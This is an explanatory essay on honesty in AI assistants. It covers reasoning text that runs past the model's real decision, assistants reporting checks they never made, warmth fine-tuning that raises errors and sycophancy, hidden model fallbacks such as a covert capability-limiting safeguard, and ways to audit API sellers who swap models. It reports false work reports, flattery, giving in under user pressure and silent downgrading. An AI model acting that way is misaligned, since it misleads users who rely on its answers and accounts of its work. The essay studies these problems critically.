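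On easier questions, which mostly required recall, the first two methods were highly accurate from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. Stopping the text once the internal signal reached high enough confidence shortened it by up to 80% with similar accuracy. Someone watching the full text would have seen the model appear to weigh options long after its choice had become predictable.

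On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and its internal signal developed at almost the same pace. GPT-OSS still showed a gap between the two, but a smaller one. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the internal signal shifted a lot. A passage like "wait, let me reconsider" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, although results were mixed on whether it appears at the moment the model changes course.

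"Theater" may be too harsh for some of the easy cases. A person who strongly suspects an answer may still check it, and that check can be sincere even if it rarely changes the answer. Users are misled if they assume that longer reasoning means the answer needed more of it.

### Reports of work that never happened

The text in a "thinking" panel doesn't have to come from the process that produced the answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 Americans to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two groups saw a panel of "thinking" text for five seconds before the advice appeared. A separate request to GPT-4o had produced this text, with instructions to stress either expertise or emotional support. The chatbot wrote its advice from the same instructions for everyone, including a third group that saw no thinking.

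The expertise text raised the average score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100, and the emotional text raised perceived empathy from 46 to 56. The third group also skipped the five-second wait, so the pause may account for some of the difference. But the wording had its own effect, because the two groups with a panel waited equally long, and those who read the emotional text rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 49, compared with 39 among those who read the expertise text.

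In one example, the expertise panel displayed a promise to rely on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The researchers describe no step in which the chatbot looked up a study. Yet one participant said the thoughts had confirmed that the information was "based on what it considered reliable sources". Another gained confidence because the chatbot "was really processing before responding". The display could also backfire, as on the mock dating site. Some participants were disappointed when basic advice followed a promising introduction.

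An assistant can make the same kind of false report in the answer itself. In the secret-number game, the model replied "DONE" when it had not settled on the number it would later give. That is harmless in a game, but a laptop buyer who reads "I've checked the shop's terms" would probably skip their own check, and could lose the price of the laptop if the assistant never opened the page. A language model can produce such a sentence whether or not it has searched, because people's writing is full of similar ones.

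A single false report may be a random error, but Shkolnikov's comparison of falsehoods that benefit the assistant with those that don't would help identify a habit. If an assistant often reports doing checks it skipped but almost never denies doing checks it made, something in its training probably favours reports that make it look diligent.

Reports of actions are easier to verify than reports of reasoning, because a web search or file change normally leaves an entry in the provider's logs. The provider can generate a message such as "Opened 3 pages" from those entries instead of having the model write it. That would be operational transparency in Buell and Norton's sense, whereas a "checking sources" label shown on a timer would not. Vague messages are less likely to mislead. Tan and colleagues suggest "analyzing your request…" to make a wait feel normal, and this is at least roughly true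 while the model is running. Even an accurate log can show only that the assistant opened the shop's terms, not that the answer relied on them.

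## Friendly tone, human-like personas and flattery

A false "I've checked the shop's terms" misleads the laptop buyer about what the assistant did. The "That's frustrating!" in the original reply could mislead in other ways. The buyer may think the assistant cares, or trust the 14-day figure more because it came with sympathy. Whatever made the assistant sympathetic may also have changed the figure it gives. Experiments so far suggest that friendly wording alone has little effect on people's trust or judgement, but that making a model friendlier can make its answers worse.

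### Feelings the assistant claims to have

The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for misleading impressions built into the way a technology normally works. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots, where typing dots and empathetic phrases encourage people to respond as they would to a person. Natale stresses that users take part. They "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception", presumably because it is easier to talk to software as if somebody were there.

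Much of this isn't deception in the sense used here. Someone who thanks a chatbot out of habit, knowing it is software, has no false belief. Natale's broader term is still useful because users can go from playing along to believing without the provider telling an identifiable lie. Narwane and colleagues therefore want auditors to follow conversations over time instead of judging single screens. They also hope that users who recognise their own part in the deception can withdraw from it, though this puts the greatest burden on the people least able to do so.

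*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) sorts systems by what they claim about themselves. A system can claim to be humanlike, to have agency (goals of its own that it acts on), or to have a self with lasting feelings and an identity.

| Level | What the system claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A robot vacuum that doesn't speak |
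| 1 | Humanlike manner, but it reminds users that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" |
| 2 | Humanlike manner and agency | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" |
| 3 | A self with feelings | Replika, a companion app that tells users it loves and misses them |

Babel and colleagues recommend level 1 for most products. They would allow level 2 only for a strong reason, such as helping children learn, and level 3 only in extreme cases, such as keeping a suicidal person talking until a human arrives. At every level, they want users to consent through a conversation about the aims, methods and risks, not through a clause in the user agreement.

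The levels depend on wording, so a single sentence can move a product between them. A vacuum that says "I love to vacuum!" goes from level 0 to level 3, and adding "I'm just kidding" brings it down to level 1. That correction seems too easy. A companion that declares its love every evening and mentions once a month that it is software would technically have corrected itself, but its user may not have changed their mind. The framework also assumes that a machine can't have feelings, which Danaher would dispute. A provider can often avoid that question by having the product describe the buyer's situation ("That's frustrating!") instead of an inner life ("I hate it when this happens").

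### Does everybody understand the persona?

Many products can use a persona without deceiving anyone, because everyone understands what it is. Similarly, nobody accuses a novelist of lying. Most adults know that the "Alex" on a bank's website is software, and if the provider also says clearly that Alex is a chatbot, it is hard to name a false belief that harms the customer.

But people who know they are talking to a chatbot can still see human qualities in it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. The researchers told everyone that it was a chatbot and instructed the model not to attribute human characteristics to itself. Afterwards, 78% of participants rated it as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

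I doubt the 75% reflects a belief that the chatbot has experiences. When the researchers asked in an open question what made the chatbot seem human or not, people mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%) or its speed (23%), and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Some may have taken "conscious" to mean alert or attentive. In a second study, making the chatbot's design more humanlike didn't change the consciousness ratings, so the persona probably didn't cause them. Still, given the 75%, it is hard to assume that everyone understands what the chatbot is as its designer does.

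The reply is weakest for vulnerable users, whom Schimmelpfennig and colleagues left to future research. Children are the clearest case. A reading tutor that says "I learn so much when you read to me!" may get a child to read more because the child believes it. Babel and colleagues call this the "Santa Claus AI" problem, since somebody has to decide when and how to tell the child the truth. Even if a parent consents to the arrangement, the child is the one with the false belief.

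Some people can be harmed without mistaking the software for a person. Narwane and colleagues discuss *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT gradually became their son's main source of companionship and reinforced an emotional dependency that discouraged him from seeking help elsewhere. These allegations don't depend on his having thought that a human was typing. A notice saying "I am an AI" corrects only the belief that the software is human. A lonely user may know that a companion is software and still believe that it would miss them, or that it understands them better than their family does, and may turn down other company as a result. Such a belief is material for the person who holds it, even if most users wouldn't share it.

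### Does friendliness make people more trusting?

Critics of humanlike design often assume that it produces misplaced trust. In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, working at Google, recruited 2,400 people in six countries and varied the chatbot's presentation and manner. The chatbot had either a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times, or a robot emoji and steady, neutral delivery. Its manner was either warm, with empathy and follow-up questions, or factual.

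The researchers measured trust with a game, played for real rewards, in which participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. Participants entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the study was large enough to rule out all but small differences. They sent the humanlike version more messages, though, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan a humanlike presentation without the added warmth lowered it. These national results are only suggestive because each version had only about 100 participants per country.

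Talking about food for a few minutes gives people little reason to rely on a chatbot, so the result may not carry over to someone seeking medical or financial advice. But there is other evidence that friendliness can fail to win trust. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that people rated companion chatbots as less likable and less trustworthy when the chatbots claimed a relationship with the user. Disclaimers that the chatbot was an AI were also associated with lower ratings for likability and for one of the two kinds of trust measured. This gives providers a commercial reason to avoid the reminders that level 1 requires, although users of companion apps may benefit from trusting them a little less.

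### Training a model to be warm

A friendly manner can do more damage when it changes the answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five existing models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o, by training them further on the rewritten replies.

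The researchers compared each warm model with its original on four types of task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 4.9 percentage points on general trivia, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. The simple average of these increases is 6.8 points, while the paper's main figure, 7.43 points, comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks and models.

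*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), published alongside the study, gives an example in which a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answered that they were and that the evidence was overwhelming. The warm model replied that it was important to acknowledge the many differing opinions.

The researchers also added a sentence to the questions, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong answer that the user believed. The warm and original versions of each model got the same text. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made.

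| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Adding anger or happiness made no significant difference, so sadness accounts for most of the effect of emotion. This matters for the vulnerable users discussed above, because the warm model's answers get worst for the people who most want a kind reply. A test that asks only neutral questions would miss much of the problem.

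The paper's abstract gives a much larger effect, error rates "+10 to +30 percentage points" higher. None of the averages in the article exceeds 12.1 points, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not explain the range. It presumably describes individual models on particular tasks or under particular conditions. The press release gives the increase in per cent instead of percentage points, with warm chatbots making "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". For a model that gets 20% of questions wrong, 30 percentage points more would mean 50% wrong, while 30 per cent more would mean 26%. The article also reports that errors rose by an average of 60% relative to each task's starting error rate, a high figure because some of those rates were low. The best summary for a typical plain question is about 7 extra errors per 100 answers.

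### Warmth or just more training?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth itself caused the extra errors. They trained three of the five models, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above, depending on the model and condition. The warm models also mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They wrote shorter replies than the originals, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Instructing an unmodified model to be warm sometimes had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

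Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three small models on it. One version of the data kept the original replies, another made them all warm, and a third matched the tone to the topic. Training on the original replies often did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. For example, the original replies cut a DeepSeek model's score on school maths problems by 27 points, compared with 23 points for the warm replies. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, casual chats and short factual tests.

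The cold-trained models are partial evidence against this objection, since they learned from the same chats and stayed accurate. But Ibrahim and colleagues ran that control only on larger models. Their small Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the general knowledge test after warmth training, the sort of broad damage Shi's team found. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any retraining of this kind, while larger ones lose it mainly when the retraining makes them warm. The most direct test would be to train a large model on the untouched replies, which neither team did.

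Some of Shi and colleagues' results also count against warmth. A smaller training set matched to the tests avoided most of the general damage. One of those tests checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. Uniformly warm training lowered the honesty scores of all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone was matched to the topic, the scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. The test has only 125 items, so each figure is rough, but all three models scored worse with uniform warmth than with matched tone. In a preliminary run on one more model, rewarding empathy directly also weakened factual recall and honesty. Retraining itself probably explains part of the damage in these experiments, and warmth seems to add to it.

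These added errors are not necessarily deception, because nothing in the training rewarded a false belief. That would change if a provider kept the warm version because users liked having their mistakes confirmed and rated it higher.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Users may well rate flattering responses higher, according to *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful actions such as lying about when a document was sent. The Reddit community had decided against the poster in every post used.

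On average, the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which appears to mean 49 percentage points. For general advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases and the community in 0%, by construction, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The models' endorsement rate for harmful actions was 47%. These rates leave out replies that took no clear side, so the 47% does not mean that models endorsed nearly half of all the harmful plans they saw. For general advice, only about 885 of a typical model's 3,027 replies counted.

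The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The flattering version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

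| Change with flattering replies (7-point scales) | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice after reading them. Training an assistant on such ratings would reward flattery, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

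The false belief is less obvious here, because whether somebody behaved badly is a judgement and Reddit isn't always right. But participants often mistook the flattering chatbots for impartial advisers, describing them as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when they were mostly repeating the participants' own views. This mistake matters because flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Someone who knew that the chatbot would have sided just as readily with the other person might still have apologised.

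The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral reply, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn rather than criticism making them contrite. However, Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The study also measured intentions and letters, not whether anyone repaired a friendship.

### Why tone mattered in one study and not the other

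One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. This had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the other experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but its flattery swayed them just as much.

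This finding is compatible with the *Nature* study because the two teams changed different things. Cheng and colleagues wrote the verdict into the reply and varied the tone, so they measured how warm wording affects a reader. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm and let the answers change, so they measured how warmth affects the model's answers. A provider that switches on a friendlier persona is also letting the model's answers change, even if it considers the persona cosmetic.

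*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested this link on newer models. It gave each model two versions of the same Reddit conflicts, one told by the poster and one told neutrally in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the model was no easier on the poster when the poster told the story. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no favouritism on this measure.

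Next, the researchers asked Claude and Gemini to be more "receptive", that is, to show that they had considered the other person's view, for example by acknowledging it or finding common ground. This request was only about manner, but it also changed the verdicts. Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. At 0.56, Claude went easier on the person asking more often than it went harder, by 12 percentage points.

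When the models instead answered first and then reworded the answer without changing the judgement, they scored 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies still became much more receptive. This is one measure in one kind of dispute, but it suggests that an assistant should decide what it thinks before deciding how to say it. With the laptop buyer who writes "I've been so down lately, and I think I have 30 days", it would first establish that the limit is 14 days and then find a kind way to say so.

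Providers don't need to remove kindness to avoid flattery. Isley and colleagues had a model reword blunt Reddit comments more tactfully, and the verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases. In a sample of these, readers rated the tactful versions 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. Even readers who agreed that the poster was in the wrong preferred the tactful versions and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Yet several common measures of sycophancy scored these versions as much more sycophantic, because they count validation and indirect wording as flattery. This criticism applies less to the main result of Cheng and colleagues, which is based only on explicit endorsements of what the user did.

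The experiments also show that two popular remedies, making flattery sound more machine-like and labelling it as AI-written, would leave its effect on users' judgement about the same. To reduce that effect, the provider has to change the assistant's flattering verdict.

### Newer models under pressure

The newer models lose their near-perfect neutrality when a user persists. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of five user messages and five replies. Another model played the user and adapted its arguments as it went. In one example, a team lead with no evidence of intent wants to file a complaint that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A good assistant would acknowledge the frustration but decline to state the accusation as fact.

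The researchers scored giving in and coldness separately. With an ordinary system prompt (the provider's hidden instructions), the models gave in, at least partly, in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations that tested for it. Like the rates in DarkBench, these come from scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour, and when the team had two versions of a scenario, it preferred one that a DeepSeek model had already failed. The rates are less informative than the timing of the failures, 94% of which came after the first reply. That helps explain why models could look impartial in the single-answer test by Isley and colleagues and still fail here. A provider who checks only opening answers will miss nearly all of these failures.

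Instructing the models to put accuracy first greatly reduced the sycophancy but made every model colder. The researchers also tried a balanced prompt on four models, instructing them to give firm judgements and acknowledge what the user had shared.

| Share of conversations failed | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy first | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: gives in | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
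| Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold or dismissive | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra: gives in | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra: cold or dismissive | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced prompt against their own scoring rules, so it would probably do less well elsewhere. On all four models, it also left more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt did. A provider choosing between the two prompts has to decide how many users it will let down with cold replies to avoid misleading one user with a warm reply. That number is surely different for a tax helper than for a companion app.

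## Hidden fallbacks and silent downgrades

A provider that picks a warmer or colder prompt sets the assistant's manner for every conversation. An assistant can also change partway through a conversation because a model fails, a quota runs out or a filter flags a request. A switch that the provider doesn't tell the user about is a hidden fallback. Engineers were building hidden fallbacks long before AI assistants existed.

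The first electronic telephone exchanges, in the 1960s, occasionally misdialled. According to Pacific Standard, the engineers thought it less obtrusive to connect the caller to a wrong number than to cut the call off or play an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, so they hung up and tried again. The fault wasted a few seconds of their time, disturbed a stranger and left them with a false belief about whose mistake it was. Callers who blamed themselves had no reason to complain, so the telephone company also heard less about its faults.

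Netflix planned for failure in a similar way. *Working with the Chaos Monkey* quotes its engineers on what happens when the recommendation system breaks: "we degrade the quality of our responses to our customers, but we still respond". Viewers get popular films instead of personal picks. Netflix (2011) called this "graceful degradation" and argued that it was necessary because no component can work all the time. Viewers may mistake the popular films for a poor guess at their taste, but they still get something to watch.

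Callers found out about the wrong number as soon as a stranger answered, and Netflix viewers had little to lose, but an assistant's users may not notice a fallback so quickly and may have more to lose. Suppose the laptop buyer asks about one shop's return terms, the assistant's search tool times out, and the assistant answers from what it learned in training. The answer "14 days from delivery" looks the same whether or not the assistant read the shop's page. If the shop requires buyers to register a return within 7 days, the buyer may find out too late. The assistant could prevent this by adding "I couldn't open the shop's page."

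### What sets off a switch

Assistants switch for four main reasons, one of which is failure. On July 20, 2026, a supplier began returning errors to GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, for requests to the model GPT-5.3 Codex. GitHub (2026) posted on its status page that it was automatically rerouting traffic and recommended choosing another model. It did not say in the update where the rerouted requests were going.

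Cost or load can also trigger a fallback. The Decoder reported that in 2025, paying ChatGPT users could send 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking before a smaller version took over. Users could look up that limit, but they had no good way to check whether OpenAI's router was also steering expensive requests to cheaper models, as some suspected. Reusing stored answers also saves money and can be just as hard to notice.

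The remaining reasons, safety and competition, are hard to tell apart. A provider that thinks its rivals are careless can cite safety when it refuses to help them, and may well be sincere.

| Trigger | Case | What changed | How users could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | GitHub Copilot, July 2026 | Requests took another route | Status page |
| Cost or load | ChatGPT's weekly limit, 2025 | A smaller model answered | Published limit |
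| Safety | Emotional chats in ChatGPT, September 2025 | A more cautious model answered | Blog post, or asking ChatGPT |
| Safety | Claude Fable 5 on cybersecurity and biology, June 2026 | An older model answered | Notice in the conversation |
| Competition and safety | Claude Fable 5 on building frontier models, June 2026 | The same model answered less well | A passage in a 319-page document |

### The Fable 5 safeguard

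Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model to that point, on June 9, 2026. The company ran it alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. In its launch post, Anthropic said the classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train another model). Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. "Users will be informed whenever this occurs," the company wrote. It said more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

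Rates for different kinds of work vary widely around that average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, includes results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. The classifiers intervened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 (the same model with some safeguards lifted) and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone.

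The system card also described a fourth kind of request, which the launch post left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay written the day after the launch, reproduces the original passage. These requests involved "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would answer them itself instead of handing them to Opus, but less well than it could, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

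Anthropic said it might alter the prompt before the model read it, add "steering vectors" (fixed patterns that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs), or apply a small amount of extra training that changes only a few of the model's parameters. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures don't measure how much worse the answers would be.

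Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, whose models might be as risky as its own but less well protected. It added that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and that a technical limit would also stop the developers most willing to ignore those terms.

Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported objections from critics of Anthropic's closed approach and from safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to cutting-edge models in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. On June 10 Anthropic told Fortune it would make the safeguard visible,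 and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. In its own apps, flagged requests about frontier development now went to the latest Opus model with a notice, as did the other three kinds of flagged request. By default, the API (the interface developers' software uses to send requests to the model) blocked these requests and returned a reason.

For about two days, the original design met the working definition of deception. Anthropic meant affected users not to notice, and they would naturally have assumed that a weakened answer was the model's best effort. That belief was material because someone could spend days building a training pipeline on the weakened advice. Anthropic had at least published the practice, so anyone who had read the passage knew that such answers were possible, but they could not know which answers were affected.

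The limit may also have been hard to confine to its target. Anthropic said early prototypes caused "repeated reasoning failures". It reported this because the model had shown apparent distress, which did not increase in the launched version.

### The case for silence

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for using an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one can have a narrower target, which allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

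The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a filter notifies users when it acts, someone trying to evade it can tell whether each attempt worked. To withstand repeated attempts, the filter has to cover many variations on a forbidden request, so it also catches more innocent requests. A hidden filter can be narrower because people can't easily tell a blocked attempt from a mediocre answer. A researcher doing harmless work may therefore be less likely to get a weaker answer from a narrow, hidden filter than from a broad, visible one.

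Later events partly support this. When Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives. One commenter on the essay had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the math in a published machine-learning paper. Weeks later, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* said longtime users were concerned about Fable 5's frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions, although the biology and chemistry filter probably caused many of those fallbacks.

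But silence also removes the main way of finding mistakes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that users can't report an error they can't see, and that complaints about wrongly flagged requests had helped Anthropic improve its earlier filters. Anthropic's staff could still review a sample of flagged requests, but they would often lack the context to know what the user was working on. The filter's scope could also grow without anyone outside the company noticing. Users might see that answers had got worse, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was a wider filter or an ordinary decline in the model.

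The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't silently weaken answers about cyberattacks and biological weapons, where evasion would be more dangerous. Perhaps silent errors would be more dangerous there too. Suppose a filter mistakes a hospital's security team for attackers, and the model gives their software a deliberately superficial check and reports no serious flaws. A refusal would be better for the team, because they would know they still had to check the software. This is an argument against silent weakening in any work where people act on the answer.

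It is also unclear whether hiding the downgrade would have stopped the people it was aimed at. Two commenters disagreed about this, though neither had tested it. One argued that a well-resourced rival would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, while ordinary users would lack the time and skill. The other replied that recognising them would be hard for anyone who had never seen the model at full strength.

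### How doubt spreads

The safeguard affected 0.03% of all requests, which was negligible for most users, but its effect on trust depends on how often it acts within one kind of work. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, it would have acted on at least 30% of their requests. They may well send far more than average, which would lower that share, but it could still be substantial.

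Suppose that the safeguard affects 10% of requests in one kind of work. Of the affected requests, 60% get poor answers, compared with 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests:

- 100 are affected, and 60 of these get poor answers.
- 900 are unaffected, and 90 of these get poor answers.

There are 150 poor answers in total, and 60 of them come from requests that the provider deliberately weakened. A user who gets a poor answer should therefore think it 40% likely that it is one of these:

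$$P(\text{weakened} \mid \text{poor}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.4$$

(About 10 of those 60 answers would have been poor anyway, so the safeguard is the actual cause of a third of the poor answers.)

With the same error rates but only 0.03% of requests affected, the chance falls to about 0.2%. But many users don't know which of these figures applies to them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes AI safety researchers who were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work counted as frontier development. If the safeguard never affects a researcher's work, but the researcher thinks there is an even chance that the work is the kind described above, they should expect 5% of their requests to be affected. They would then conclude that a poor answer is 24% likely to be deliberate, when the true chance is zero.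 They may abandon a good tool, or pay to rerun every disappointing request on another model.

If users trusted the provider to show a notice with every switch, they could be sure whether they had been switched to another model. They can't easily tell from quality alone. The commenter who was moved to Opus 4.8 said the work was still good and that only the notice had revealed the switch.

### Emotional chats and flagged code

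A hidden switch can also move a user to a model that the provider considers better. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would route some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Under the plan, which Reece (2025) quoted and welcomed, a reasoning model would answer "regardless of which model a person first selected" when the system detected signs such as "acute distress".

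Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was changing models mid-chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison that OpenAI was testing a router that worked message by message and switched models only temporarily. The router now switched for "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. The Decoder reported that the change was obvious only if users asked about it.

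Whether this is a downgrade depends on what the user wants. A reasoning model may well be safer for someone in crisis, but some people had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, for its manner. After OpenAI briefly withdrew it that August, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a user who credited its "warmth and understanding" with helping them through depression. If the router switched such a user to a reasoning model just when they were most upset, they might conclude that the companion they knew had turned cold towards them.

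OpenAI had a plausible reason not to announce each switch, since a message such as "You seem distressed, so we have changed the model" could embarrass people or stop them talking. It could avoid this by putting the model's name on every reply, so that users would see the name change but not the reason. Sam Altman had said in August that ChatGPT would start to display the model in use. Letting users ask is a poor substitute, even for those who suspect a switch, because a language model can't look up which server it is running on, and its answer is only as accurate as the information the software gives it.

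OpenAI's coding product, Codex, moved from silent model switching to visible checks within months. In February 2026, a subscriber who had been using GPT-5.3-Codex all day noticed that it had become slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging and posted the result in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The log listed GPT-5.2, an older model, as the one that had answered.

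This was a single user's log, but OpenAI acknowledged the practice. A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum, quoted OpenAI's explanation that automated checks for suspicious cybersecurity activity could reroute users to another model. It also said it planned to add notifications, so the switching had started before they were ready. The same participant suspected that OpenAI was secretly testing different models on subscribers, and concluded that "your choice is not really your choice". For developers who used the API, OpenAI planned to return an error instead of an answer from another model.

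OpenAI says that with GPT-5.6, Codex tells the user when a request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. The user can wait or, where the option appears, retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", but the promise covers only that control. An account with many flagged requests may also face checks on unrelated requests for a while, though its owner can see why the answers are slow.

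### Sellers that swap the model

Many assistants run on models that their providers rent from another company through an API. If that company substitutes a cheaper model, it may deceive both the assistant's provider and its users. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes ways a seller might be tempted to do this. A seller that charges for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, could run the 70B version, which has about a sixth as many parameters. It could also run a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Or it might send requests to a substitute only when the right model is overloaded.

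An outside auditor sees only the text that comes back, so a dishonest seller can mislead the auditor by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the genuine model, or by swapping in a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose the genuine model gets 80% of test questions right and the cheaper one 70%. A seller that swaps a fifth of requests will score about 78%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the auditor can't rule out that the seller is honest and the score was low by chance.

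Better tests compare the answers themselves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that fingerprinting methods, which look for a model's characteristic patterns, can miss quantised copies. It proposes a test based on ranks. In outline, an auditor with a genuine copy of the model has it answer a prompt many times, scores each answer, and sees where the seller's answer ranks among them. If the seller runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall at any rank. Over many prompts, ranks that cluster at one end or in the middle suggest that the models differ. The paper tried the approach on quantised, retrained and fully replaced models and on three major public APIs.

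This kind of test suits open models, because auditors can run those models themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a reference copy of their closed models, so customers of those companies have to rely on labels and logs. A statistical test also covers a seller's responses to many requests, so it can't show which model wrote a particular answer. Any difference it detects may have an innocent cause, such as the seller changing a setting or the model's hidden instructions.

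### Placeholder results and hidden people

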